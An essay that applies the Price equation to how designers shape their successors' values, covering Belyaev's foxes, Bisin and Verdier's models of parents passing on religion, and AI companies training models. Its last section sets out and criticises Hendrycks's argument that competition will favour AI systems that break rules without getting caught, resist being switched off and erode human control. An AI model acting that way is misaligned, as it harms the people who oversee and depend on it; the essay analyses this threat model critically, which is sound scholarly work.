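# How selection changes when designers choose the values of their successors

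## Selection, inheritance and design

Natural selection changes a population because some members leave more descendants than others, and those descendants resemble them. Over many generations, the traits of the members with the most descendants become common. Parents do not choose which traits they pass on.

Some agents can influence the values of the agents that follow them. Human parents try to raise children who share their religion or politics. AI companies train models to follow written principles, and use existing models to help train new ones. Still hypothetical cases include AI systems that build their own replacements without human help, emulations (software that reproduces how a particular human brain works closely enough to act as that person would), and patient agents that settle other star systems. In each case, a present agent creates or trains another to act after it or in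 its place. The new agent is a *successor system*, and whoever decides what it will value is its *designer*. *Values*, or preferences, are what a system tends to bring about when it can choose, so the word can apply to a company or a program without implying that it has an inner life.

When designers choose their successors' values, a value can spread in two ways. Its holders may multiply faster than other agents, which takes generations, or designers may decide to put it into their successors, which can take a single generation. Evolutionary biologists already have the tools to distinguish the two.

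### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which are the usual starting point for discussions of selection. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to future generations (heritable fitness). As long as all three hold, the population evolves. *Fitness* here means the number of successors, or the amount of resources, that a system leaves to the next generation.

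The third condition, that offspring resemble their parents, can be met without genes. Lewontin wrote that a population would evolve whether the correlation came from Mendelian genes, from material in the cell outside the nucleus, or from culture. A daughter who adopts her mother's opinions can meet the condition, and so can a model trained on the outputs of an older model. The resemblance can be slight, since, as Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, parents and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Evolution by natural selection does not require scarcity either. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster still takes over.

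Lewontin's 1970 wording, which requires fitness to be heritable, has a flaw. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, but in the next generation height makes no difference to reproduction. The population has grown taller even though fitness is not heritable. Godfrey-Smith therefore prefers a later version of Lewontin's list, which requires the *trait* to be heritable. This is the natural reading for values, since the value itself has to be passed down.

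The three conditions do not specify where variation comes from or who does the selecting, as Boudry and Friederich observe in *The Selfish Machine*. Godfrey-Smith likewise holds that selection can still occur when variation is "directed" towards what is useful rather than random, though selection may then explain less of the result. A world full of designers can therefore meet all three conditions, so they are too coarse to show what design changes.

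They are also too coarse to guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith takes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which twelve individuals differ in wealth. The richer ones have more offspring, and wealth is strongly heritable (0.74 on a scale where 1 means that differences between parents carry over in full). But some offspring end up a little poorer than their parents, and this loss exactly cancels the effect of the richer individuals' extra offspring, so average wealth stays the same. To see why, one has to measure selection and inheritance separately.

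### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory in London, found a way to do this. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives his equation in a few lines of algebra.

Each system *i* in a population makes up a share qᵢ of that population, holds a given value to degree zᵢ, and has fitness wᵢ. If systems either hold the value or don't, z is 1 for holders and 0 for the rest, so the mean of z is the share of holders. The population averages of z and w are z̄ and w̄, and zᵢ′ is the average z among the successors of system *i*.

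The successors of system *i* make up a share qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the next generation, so the new average is

Σ qᵢ (wᵢ/w̄) zᵢ′

Now write each zᵢ′ as the maker's own value plus the difference between successor and maker, zᵢ + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ). The sum splits in two:

Σ qᵢ (wᵢ/w̄) zᵢ + Σ qᵢ (wᵢ/w̄)(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

Subtract the old average z̄. Because relative fitness w/w̄ averages 1, the first sum minus z̄ is the covariance between relative fitness and z. The result is the Price equation:

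Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄)(z′ − z)]

The first piece is the *selection term*, the part of the change that comes from some systems leaving more successors than others. The second is the *transmission term*, the part that comes from successors differing from their makers, with each maker weighted by its fitness. In Brandon's example, the selection term is positive, the transmission term is negative, and they add up to zero.

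Price also showed that the selection term equals the variance of z multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating fitness to z. The term is therefore zero if every system holds the same value, however useful that value is, or if the systems' values differ but are unrelated to how many successors each system leaves.

The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever happens and predicts nothing. Some critics therefore consider it empty, and Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that the equation defines selection in a way that covers every case, which no particular model can do. The critics are right that the equation is not enough to make a forecast. That also requires an assumption about how successors come to differ from their makers, and where there are designers,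 this is an assumption about what they will choose.

The Price equation is also hard to apply in practice because it requires knowing who descends from whom. Ideas pass back and forth between people, and a language model may inherit traits from a company, several earlier models and millions of human writers. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) extends the equation to cases where being a parent or an offspring is a matter of degree, but someone still has to estimate the degrees.

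### Random mutation and directed change

In genetics, the transmission term is usually close to zero. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, gives the reasons: cells copy DNA faithfully, each parental gene normally has an equal chance of reaching the egg or sperm, and mutations are random with respect to what would be useful. Individual offspring do differ from their parents, but the differences tend to average out. Where they don't, the net effect is mostly harmful, since a random change to a working organism is more likely to do harm than good. Biologists who see a steady trend in a population can therefore usually attribute it to selection.

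That inference fails when minds reshape what they pass on. Nettle simulated populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each newcomer learned from five singers of the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and copied them accurately. In the second, they picked teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, virtuosos with complicated songs attracted the most pupils, but the pupils simplified what they heard. Songs grew simpler in all three versions, and the three curves look almost identical, although selection drove the change in the first, was absent from the second and favoured complicated songs in the third.

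Laboratory work supports this. In transmission-chain experiments, each participant hears a story or a tune and reproduces it for the next. Everyone has exactly one "descendant", so there can be no selection. Yet Nettle reports that regular grammar and familiar musical rhythms emerge within a few rounds. He connects this with the contrast between Darwin and Lamarck. Lamarck thought that organisms change their own type in a useful direction, which amounts to a large transmission term. Darwin discovered that well-designed creatures would appear even if that term were zero.

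Nettle's forgetful singers change their tradition by accident, whereas a designer makes changes deliberately and can make large ones. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) describes DNA mutations as small, random and approximately reversible, but expects AI systems to design descendants that may have little in common with their parents after a single generation. Such large changes can make the transmission term larger than the selection term, and designers can choose its direction. Fisher's fundamental theorem, that without mutation average fitness can only rise, then no longer applies, because its proof sets the transmission term to zero.

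### A worked example

A *lineage* is a system and all the successors that descend from it. To illustrate the difference in scale with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of lineages hold a certain value and that these lineages grow 5% faster per generation than the rest.

Under selection alone, each generation multiplies the ratio of holders to non-holders by 1.05. For the holders' share to grow from 10% to 90%, the ratio has to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. That takes ln 81 / ln 1.05, or about 90 generations.

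In the first of those generations, average fitness is 0.1 × 1.05 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.005. The variance of z is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the slope is 0.05/1.005, so the selection term is about 0.0045 and the share of holders rises from 10% to about 10.45%. The share rises faster in the middle of the range, where variance is greatest, but with a 5% advantage selection never raises it by more than about 1.2 percentage points in one generation.

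If half of the designers who lack the value choose to give it to their successors, the share rises much faster. Non-holders produce 0.9/1.005, or 89.6%, of the next generation, and half of those successors have a value that their makers lacked, so the transmission term is 0.448. Adding this to the original share of 0.10 and the selection term of 0.0045 gives a new share of about 55%. If half of the remaining non-holders make the same choice in each later generation, the share reaches 78% in the second and just under 90% in the third.

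The size of the transmission effect depends almost entirely on the assumption that half of the designers convert, and nothing in the equation supports that assumption. But transmission would match selection even if only one in 200 of the other designers adopted the value. Selection becomes the main force again only if designers are rather strongly attached to their own values or have very little power over their successors.

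Designers also do not have to choose what grows fastest. They might adopt the value because they see its holders prospering, in which case both terms have the same sign, but they might also respond to an argument, a law or a fashion. If half of the holders instead decided not to pass the value on, its share would fall to about 5% in one generation, even though its growth advantage had not changed.

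### The farm foxes

Breeders fall between nature and a designer because they choose which individuals reproduce but cannot choose the offspring's traits directly. The best-known example of strict breeding changing temperament is the fox experiment that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in Novosibirsk in 1959.

Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes how Belyaev selected foxes for tameness alone, starting with 100 vixens and 30 males, mostly from an Estonian fur farm. Every month from the age of one month, each pup was tested by an experimenter who offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the staff sorted them into classes, from those that fled or bit to those that wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation they had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and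 licked people as dogs do. In the years before Trut wrote, the staff typically allowed no more than 4 or 5% of the male offspring and about 20% of the females to breed.

The staff did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people short, so that any change would be genetic. To check that it was, they gave newborn pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between mothers of different temperament. According to Trut, about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive response to the experimenter was genetic. If that figure is a heritability, pups inherited only about a third of their parents' difference from the average. On that reading, the transmission term for behaviour in Price's equation offset much of the gain from selection.

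Even so, the population changed a great deal. Trut gives the share of elite foxes from the tenth generation on. *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, a Scientific American article by the experiment's leader, gives a figure for the sixth generation, and Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog* gives one for the seventh.

| Generation | Share of elite foxes | Source |
|---|---|---|
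| 6th | 2% | Scientific American |
| 7th | 10% | Undark |
| 10th | 18% | Trut |
| 20th | 35% | Trut |
| 30th to 35th | 70–80% | Trut |

The "elite" share rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points per generation between the tenth and twentieth generations. It rose by eight points from the sixth to the seventh, the only consecutive generations in the table. Because "elite" is a cut-off on a continuous scale, these shares are only a rough guide to how far average temperament moved.

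Trut acknowledges that the breeders also started with foxes tamer than wild ones, since fur farmers had kept foxes from the beginning of the century. *Fear and Foxes*, a 2020 teaching primer, notes that a partly tame founding stock makes the speed of the change harder to measure. Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, take the rapid response of the first ten generations as strong evidence that selection worked on genetic variation already present in the founders. Belyaev could make a disposition common only once it had appeared in some of the foxes.

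He did control the direction of change. In 1970 the institute began a second line, bred for aggression towards people, and after more than 40 generations the two lines differ sharply in behaviour and measurably in their genes. Boudry and Friederich argue that intelligent agents can steer evolution through variation or through selection, and that steering selection matters more, because a selector with foresight determines which traits prevail even when the variation is random. The two fox lines support this view as far as direction is concerned. But the worked example suggests that steering variation, which the fox breeders could not do, matters more for speed, since it moves a population by 45 points in a generation.

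### Where selection acts under design

Selection still matters once designers can write their successors' values, because it acts on at least three other differences.

Designers themselves differ in fitness. A designer who runs out of money or computing power makes no successors, whatever values she would have given them. One who controls half the resources may set the values of half the next generation. If rich designers favour different values from poor ones, competition among designers shapes the values of their successors too.

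Designers also differ in their design policies, the rules by which they pick their successors' values. Two lineages might hold the same values today but follow different policies. In one, every designer copies its own values exactly, while in the other, every designer gives its successors whichever values grew fastest in the previous generation. The lineages would look the same at first, but over time one may outgrow the other, making its policy more common. The lineage exponent in Harris's model measures how well a program's whole line of descendants designs successful descendants of its own. A policy that looks disadvantageous in the first generation can score higher on that measure.

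The third difference is *fidelity*, the probability that a successor holds the values its designer intended. In the worked example, if only 80% of the successors that should hold the value do, its share after one generation is 44% instead of 55%. Fidelity matters even more when nobody new is adopting the value. At a share of 10%, a 5% growth advantage makes up for a failure rate of at most about 4.3%. Above that rate, the value's share falls even though its holders leave more successors than others do, much as in Brandon's example. Unintended change of this kind is called *value drift*. Lineages that prevent it keep whatever advantage their values confer, so selection can favour reliable methods of design as well as particular values.

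### Five questions

Parents, companies, AI models and emulations have very different powers over their successors. Five questions make it possible to compare them.

1. **Who designs?** It may be one agent or many, and the designer may be of a different kind from the successor, as when a company trains a model.
2. **What is passed on?** A parent hands down genes and an upbringing, while an emulation could hand down a complete copy of itself. The answer determines how close a successor can come to what its designer intended.
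3. **What does selection act on?** The candidates are the values themselves, the designers, their policies and the fidelity of the process. Where none of these differ, or where the differences have no effect on fitness, there is no selection.
4. **How fast do values change?** The foxes serve as the benchmark here: a few percentage points per generation, under a breeder who selected strictly for a single trait.
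5. **In which direction do they change?** Selection moves a population towards whatever leaves more successors. Designers may want the same thing, something else, or simply more agents like themselves.

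## Parents who try to pass on their values

Human parents have only partial control over their successors' values, because they share the upbringing with teachers, friends and strangers. Many still spend a lot of time and money trying to pass on their values. The economists Bisin and Verdier built the best-developed mathematical account of this effort in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001). They treat raising a child as a decision with costs and benefits, and work out what happens to a population in which every parent makes that decision.

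### Imperfect empathy

Bisin and Verdier assume that parents feel "imperfect empathy". Such parents want their children to live well, but judge the child's life by their own values rather than the child's. Suppose a devout mother foresees that if her son grows up secular, he will spend his Sundays hiking and enjoy them. He would consider those Sundays well spent, but she considers them wasted, so she would rather he grew up devout.

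A parent of type *i* values a child of the same type at Vᵢᵢ and a child of type *j* at Vᵢⱼ. Imperfect empathy makes Vᵢᵢ larger than Vᵢⱼ. Bisin and Verdier call the difference, ΔVᵢ, the parent's "cultural intolerance", a technical term that refers only to how much the parent minds having a child of type *j*.

Parents with perfect empathy would judge each possible life by the values of the child who leads it, so they would have no special reason to favour their own values. In a companion article, Bisin and Verdier (2001) find that everyone in such a population ends up with the same preferences. Bulte and Horan (2011), in *Intergenerational transmission of preferences*, also find that one trait takes over, and that history and expectations together determine which one.

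### How hard parents try

In the basic model, every parent has one child, and a share *q* of the adults are of type *i*. A parent of type *i* passes on that type directly with probability dᵢ. If that fails, the child copies a random member of society, who is of type *i* with probability *q*.

To find the change in *q* over one generation, count the children who switch. A share *q* of all children have type-*i* parents. Of these, a fraction 1 − dᵢ escape direct influence, and a fraction 1 − q of those copy someone of type *j*, so q(1 − dᵢ)(1 − q) leave type *i*. By the same reasoning, (1 − q)(1 − dⱼ)q join it. Subtracting the leavers from the joiners gives

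Δq = q(1 − q)(dᵢ − dⱼ)

If dᵢ and dⱼ were fixed, the type with the higher success rate would eventually take over. But effort is costly, and a type-*i* parent's effort matters only when the child would otherwise have copied someone of type *j*, which happens with probability 1 − q. If the cost of effort is ½d², parents do best to choose

dᵢ = (1 − q)ΔVᵢ and dⱼ = qΔVⱼ

Parents in a small minority try hard to pass on their values, since their children are unlikely to pick them up from other people, while parents in a large majority make little effort. Bisin and Verdier call this pattern "cultural substitution". They prove that when it holds for both types of parent, the population settles at the same mix of types whatever the starting mix, as long as both types are present at the start.

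Suppose type-*i* parents mind twice as much as type-*j* parents, with ΔVᵢ = 0.6 and ΔVⱼ = 0.3. Then dᵢ = 0.6(1 − q) and dⱼ = 0.3q.

| Share of type *i* | dᵢ | dⱼ | Change in one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.03 | +4.6 points |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.09 | +6.9 points |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.15 | +3.8 points |
| 67% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.27 | −1.9 points |

The two success rates are equal when 0.6(1 − q) = 0.3q, which gives q = 2/3. Type *j* survives as a third of the population even though its parents care only half as much. Starting from 10%, type *i* takes seven generations to pass one half, and its share never grows by much more than seven points in a generation. Measured in generations, this is roughly the pace of Belyaev's foxes, but a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years.

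At q = 2/3 the efforts of the two groups cancel, and the shares would stay the same if every parent stopped trying. Bisin and Verdier conclude that parents waste resources, because the shares could follow the same path with less effort on both sides. That holds for the population's path, but without any effort, a type-*j* parent's chance of having a type-*j* child would drop from 47% to 33%.

The stable mixture also depends on how upbringing works. In another version of the model, which Bisin and Verdier call "It takes a village to raise a child", a parent's effort succeeds only if a randomly met role model has the same trait. Parents with a rare trait then have little reason to try. With the same intolerances of 0.6 and 0.3, type *i* takes over if its share *q* starts above 1/3 and disappears if it starts below.

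### Adding a difference in fertility

Because every parent so far has exactly one child, the selection term of the Price equation is zero and all the change is transmission. But Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, note that their formula is a version of the replicator equation, a standard description of natural selection, with dᵢ − dⱼ as the difference in "cultural fitness". The two descriptions count different people as parents. If a child's parent is whoever the child copied, then adults of the more successful type have more children, each child matches its parent exactly, and all the change is selection. If the parent is the person who raised the child, all the change is transmission. The second definition is the useful one here because the people it counts as parents are the ones trying to shape the result.

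Suppose that type-*j* parents have twice as many children as type-*i* parents, while both try as hard as before. The population settles where fertility times direct success is equal for the two types, so 0.6(1 − q) = 2 × 0.3q and q = 1/2. Doubling type *j*'s fertility cuts type *i*'s share of the population from two-thirds to a half, which is a large effect but far from extinction.

At this point selection and transmission cancel, as they did in Brandon's example of wealth. Adults of type *i* are half the population but have only a third of the children, so the selection term is −16.7 percentage points. The transmission term is +16.7 points, because more children of type-*j* parents become type *i* than children of type-*i* parents become type *j*.

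Bisin and Verdier show that when parents can adjust their effort to pass on their values, both types survive at any fixed ratio of fertilities, and a type's share rises with its relative fertility. If parents could not adjust their effort, and both types had the same fixed success rate, the more fertile type would take over completely, however slight its advantage. If parents can choose the size of their family but not their effort, those in the majority have more children, because their children are more likely to turn out as they wish, and the population usually becomes uniform. When parents choose both, at least one stable mixture of types exists under fairly mild conditions.

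### Religion in the United States

Bisin and Verdier (2000), in *Beyond the Melting Pot*, extended the theory to marriage and predicted that members of minorities search harder for a spouse from their own group and put more resources into raising children in it. Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2004), in *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States*, applied this version to data. They chose religion because surveys measure it fairly well, most families want to pass it on, and it has little effect on Americans' economic opportunities.

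Their data came from the 1972 to 1996 rounds of the General Social Survey, a nearly annual national survey. They kept 13,790 married respondents in 23 states and sorted them into Protestants, Catholics, Jews and "Others", most of whom had no religion. When both parents were Protestant, 92% of the children were Protestant. The figure was 86% for two Catholics and 93% for two Jews. The fractions for Jewish couples are all multiples of 1/27, however, which suggests a very small sample. When a Protestant had married a Catholic, 51% of the children were Protestant and 31% Catholic.

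A same-faith marriage therefore helps parents a great deal in passing on their faith, and people do seek one out. In Tennessee, Catholics were 4% of the sample, yet 66% of them had married other Catholics.

Bisin and colleagues then estimated the intolerances and costs that made their model best fit these rates. Because each group's share of the population varies by state, they could estimate, for instance, how much Catholics mind having Protestant children separately from how much Protestants mind having Catholic ones. The two estimates were close, at 153 and 125 on the model's arbitrary scale. Jewish parents' intolerance of every other group was above 500, while Catholics' intolerance of Jews was only 15. The model fitted the data better when parents chose their effort than when effort was fixed.

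This is decent evidence that parents act on a strong wish for children of their own faith. The rest of the theory has weaker support. The full model reproduced marriage rates acceptably (p = 0.11), but it failed a conventional test of fit once the children's religion was included (p = 0.017).

The claim that minorities try harder also needs qualifying. Among Protestants and Catholics, estimated effort rises with the group's share of the state's population until the share reaches about three-quarters, and then falls, whereas cultural substitution requires it to fall throughout. Bringing up a child in a faith is much harder where few people share it, which partly offsets the minority's stronger motive.

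The method also can't distinguish strong preferences from low costs, because Bisin and colleagues had to assume that costs are the same for every religion. They roughly estimate that a child staying Jewish is worth $10–20 million to the parents. I doubt that anyone's preferences are that strong, and Bisin and colleagues concede that Jews may have lower costs of marrying within the group.

The long-run simulations by Bisin and colleagues deserve the least weight. When the simulations start from the religious make-up of New York or Illinois, everyone is eventually Jewish. When they start from that of California or Texas, about 90% end up Protestant and the rest Others. Catholics die out in both cases. The process takes up to 45 generations with unchanged parameters, and Bisin and colleagues present it as an illustration rather than a forecast. When they treated Black and white Protestants as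 separate groups, the Jewish majority vanished, and a small adjustment to one parameter brought it back. Some observers had predicted the disappearance of American Jews from straight-line projections of intermarriage rates. The simulations do establish that such projections are unreliable when people respond to being a minority.

Theorists have since tested whether minorities still survive under other assumptions, with mixed results. Bisin and Verdier report in their survey that minorities survive when social networks are added to the model, at least when people do not cluster with their own kind. But Wu and Zhang found that in a population with two extremes and a centre, moderates can disappear if parents at each extreme mind the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they mind the centre. Della Lena and Panebianco dropped the assumption that parents know how common their group is. Members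 of a tiny group have little room to underestimate its size, so when they misjudge it they overestimate it. They then relax their efforts to pass on their values too soon, and the group may die out.

### Guided variation

In Bisin and Verdier's basic model, parents always want their children to share their values. Their deliberate efforts only preserve values, and children adopt different ones only when those efforts fail. In reality, people often pick up a belief or habit from others, adjust it in the light of experience, and teach the adjusted version. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson call this "guided variation" in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*.

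Suppose that every farmer in a valley learns to sow on 1 April, although 21 April would give the best harvest. Each farmer experiments, moves a quarter of the way towards the better date, and teaches her children her new date. The farmers sow on 6 April after one generation and on about 10 April after two. Selection had no differences to act on, because all the farmers began with the same date. Guided variation can still change the date, because its strength depends on how far people are from the better practice and how much they learn.

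The farmers can judge their choices by the harvest, but values are harder to judge. A person who asks whether her religion has served her well has to judge it by something else she values, such as her health, her income or her neighbours' approval. Some newer models of parenting let parents weigh one value against another in this way. Bisin and Verdier describe one by Giavazzi and colleagues in which parents want to pass on a minority culture but also care how useful it will be to the child at work. Such parents may accept, or even encourage, a change that imperfect empathy alone would lead them to resist.

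### What parents cannot control

When the population in the worked example has settled at q = 2/3, fidelity is 73% for type-*i* parents and 47% for type-*j* parents. More than half of the children of type-*j* parents become type *i*, but type *j* remains a third of the population because an equal number of children of type-*i* parents become type *j*. The chance that a type-*j* family stays type *j* for three generations is only about 10%. A value can therefore last indefinitely in a population even though most of the lineages that hold it lose it.

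Same-faith couples in the American data did far better than that, but even they could not keep other influences out. In several of the models that Bisin and Verdier survey, children choose their own identity under peer pressure, and parents try to limit that pressure. Some parents raise a child more strictly than they live themselves because they expect friends to pull the child back. If enough parents do this, each generation can end up more divided than the last.

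Leaders can also influence what parents want. Hauk and Mueller added religious or political leaders who can make parents more intolerant by praising their own group's way of life or disparaging the alternative. This helps a leader who wants more followers. A leader who profits from the group's efforts may even want outsiders to dislike the group, because its members make more effort when it is shrinking.

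Parents also have no reliable way to check whether they have passed on their values. In Della Lena and Panebianco's model, parents guess how effective they are, and those who guess wrongly put in too much effort or too little. Parents can watch what a child does, but a teenager who goes to church to avoid an argument looks much like one who believes. The difference may become visible only after the child has left home, when the parents can do little about it.

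## Companies that choose the values of AI models

Companies that train AI models have far more control over the models than parents have over their children. They can write down the values they want, reward a model for acting on them, test the result and discard it if they dislike it. They can also replace every copy of the old model within days. The transmission term of the Price equation can therefore be very large. Researchers disagree about how much selection still matters under these conditions and whether it would make AI systems dangerous.

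### Writing values down and training them in

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, called a constitution. A company can revise its intentions between one model and the next, without waiting for a useful variant to arise by chance. Anthropic's first constitution, published in 2023, was mostly a list of short principles. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a much longer document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants.

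A new document has little effect until the company uses it to train a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of data and trains it further on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

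The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The Model Spec's influence on the result therefore depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal. A company could change its models' values considerably by adjusting those weights, without editing the document.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks, and experienced staff talk to the new model. If it looks promising, a small number of users receive it in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the current version. In its first year, GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, went through five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. If each update counts as a generation, a generation lasts two or three months.

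Selection can happen at several points in this process. Staff choose among candidate models, and may use customers' reactions to decide. Customers choose among the products of different companies. A company that loses too many customers can't afford to train its next model, so it doesn't get to choose that model's values. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, far fewer than the 130 foxes Belyaev started with, so a single executive's decision can outweigh any steady advantage that one set of values has over another.

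### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will override designers' choices. He reasons that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

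He begins his case for the first premise by showing that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Each generation resembles the last, because developers customise old models, imitate successful ones and reuse datasets and designs even when they train a model from scratch. They also differ in fitness, because people copy and use some systems more than others.

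Competition then has to be strong enough to override the designers' preferences. Hendrycks imagines companies that begin by checking everything their AI systems do. After months without a correction, the checks look like a waste of money, and companies that keep them fall behind those that don't. He sees the same pattern in the history of the field, where developers repeatedly gave up some understanding and control for better performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself. Large language models developed abilities that their makers had neither planned nor predicted.

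The second premise is based on biology. A lion that kills cubs fathered by other males can mate with their mothers sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions. Hendrycks expects something similar among AI systems. A system instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught, so the second will sometimes do better for its owner. Systems that are hard to switch off will outlast those that are easy to switch off.

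Animals cooperate mainly with relatives and with partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms could help AI systems cooperate with one another but would not protect people, who would be too unlike the systems and have too little to offer them. He also does not think that a few careful developers could solve the problem, because if some build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

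Hendrycks expects competitive pressure to grow once AI systems can edit their own values. He argues that a system that cared about anything besides its own fitness would lose to one that did not, so AI systems would eventually stop valuing beauty, pleasure and friendship. He calls this "fitness convergence", and accepts that unprecedented global coordination could reduce competition enough to prevent it.

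The argument depends heavily on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whatever the system is trying to do. An AI that takes over someone's job often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, because this reduces human control. Systems that are selfish in this broad sense will almost certainly spread, since companies pay for automation. But a system can put a translator out of work without resisting being switched off. The catastrophic conclusion requires systems that do resist, and these examples do little to show that competition will produce them.

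The history is also less one-sided than Hendrycks suggests. Competition has produced models that are harder to understand than Deep Blue, but it has not eroded every property that makes a system safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that companies rush to correct chatbots that encourage suicide or make other dangerous suggestions, and that some models have become so cautious that customers complain of boredom.

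### More and less Darwinian populations

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* as a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs do too, and breeders have made most dogs friendly. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI systems undergo natural selection in a minimal sense that includes dog breeding, but his conclusions follow only from blind selection.

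Boudry and Friederich distinguish the two using a framework that Godfrey-Smith developed in a 2009 book. He asks how closely a population resembles the clearest cases of natural selection, instead of whether it undergoes natural selection. O'Connor's (2012) review of the book, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists the five dimensions Godfrey-Smith proposes. The table below applies them to AI models.

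| Dimension | Clear cases of natural selection | AI models trained by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | High, with occasional mutations | Exact between copies of one model, uncertain between versions |
| Abundance of variation | Plentiful, from mutation and sex | A modest number of models, which differ mostly because engineers changed something |
| Competition within the population | Often strong | Strong between companies, though each company decides which of its own models compete |
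| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Small changes usually have small effects on fitness | Small changes in training can have large effects |
| Dependence of success on intrinsic character | Mostly the organism's own traits | The model's traits, but also its price, its marketing and whether it is the default |

These dimensions are hard to measure. O'Connor notes that a population's many traits may differ in fidelity, and that averaging across them can hide what matters. A landscape that is flat in one half and jagged in the other could get the same score as one that is moderately bumpy throughout. Godfrey-Smith responds that the scores can be as coarse as "high" and "low", because the framework is a way of thinking about populations, not of measuring them. It can show that AI models are an unusual case, but not how dangerous they are.

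Boudry and Friederich add that in the clearest biological cases, traits pass from parents to offspring, and lines of descent branch like a tree. Companies also borrow from their competitors, especially when some publish their models openly, so separate lines merge. Designers also make much larger changes than mutation does. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages become tangled.

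That is true of natural selection, but it does not make the outcome any safer. Suppose two companies each have half the market, and one gives its models a harmful trait that makes its business grow 10% faster per release. Through growth alone, the trait would take about 23 releases to reach 90% of the market. If the other company notices the trait and copies it, it reaches the whole market with the next release. Copying makes the process much less Darwinian, but it also spreads the harmful trait much faster. Hendrycks expects companies with weaker designs to copy stronger ones. Copying could spread a safety technique just as quickly if companies wanted it.

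Another idea in Godfrey-Smith's book is more useful here. When cells join to form a body, they largely stop competing, because a cell's chances of reproducing come to depend more on its place in the body and less on its own qualities. Godfrey-Smith calls this "de-Darwinizing", O'Connor reports. A company can do something similar to its models by deciding for itself which ones to run. Competition then shifts from the models to the companies, as it shifts from cells to whole animals. Hendrycks's argument then holds only if competition among companies changes what they look for in a model.

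### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich think the best comparison for AI is domestication, which biologists usually define by control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI models are much more like farm animals, because people decide which models to build and release, as people at OpenAI did with GPT-4 and GPT-5.

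A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Some breeders have selected dogs for aggression, and an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill. But Boudry and Friederich see little reason for anyone to want a system that turns on its owner. Even hostile governments would reject weapons that pursue goals of their own. Designers would ordinarily weed out systems that showed signs of a desire for dominance, so those systems would leave fewer successors.

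Boudry and Friederich point to two industries that became safer despite competition. They use these examples to answer an objection Hendrycks could raise, that designers under competitive pressure do not get to choose. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. In the early years of nuclear power, critics expected competing operators to cut corners, but nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced. Customers and regulators rewarded safety in both industries.

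They acknowledge that AI differs from aviation in important ways. A general-purpose system can fail in far more ways than a reactor can, and its engineers often don't know why it does what it does. On the second point, they reply that for most of history breeders didn't know how heredity worked and still produced the animals they wanted, although some crops unexpectedly turned poisonous. This is a fair answer to the claim that companies can't select for the traits they want in systems they don't understand. It is less reassuring about safety, since a company might release an AI model to hundreds of millions of people before discovering that it was harmful.

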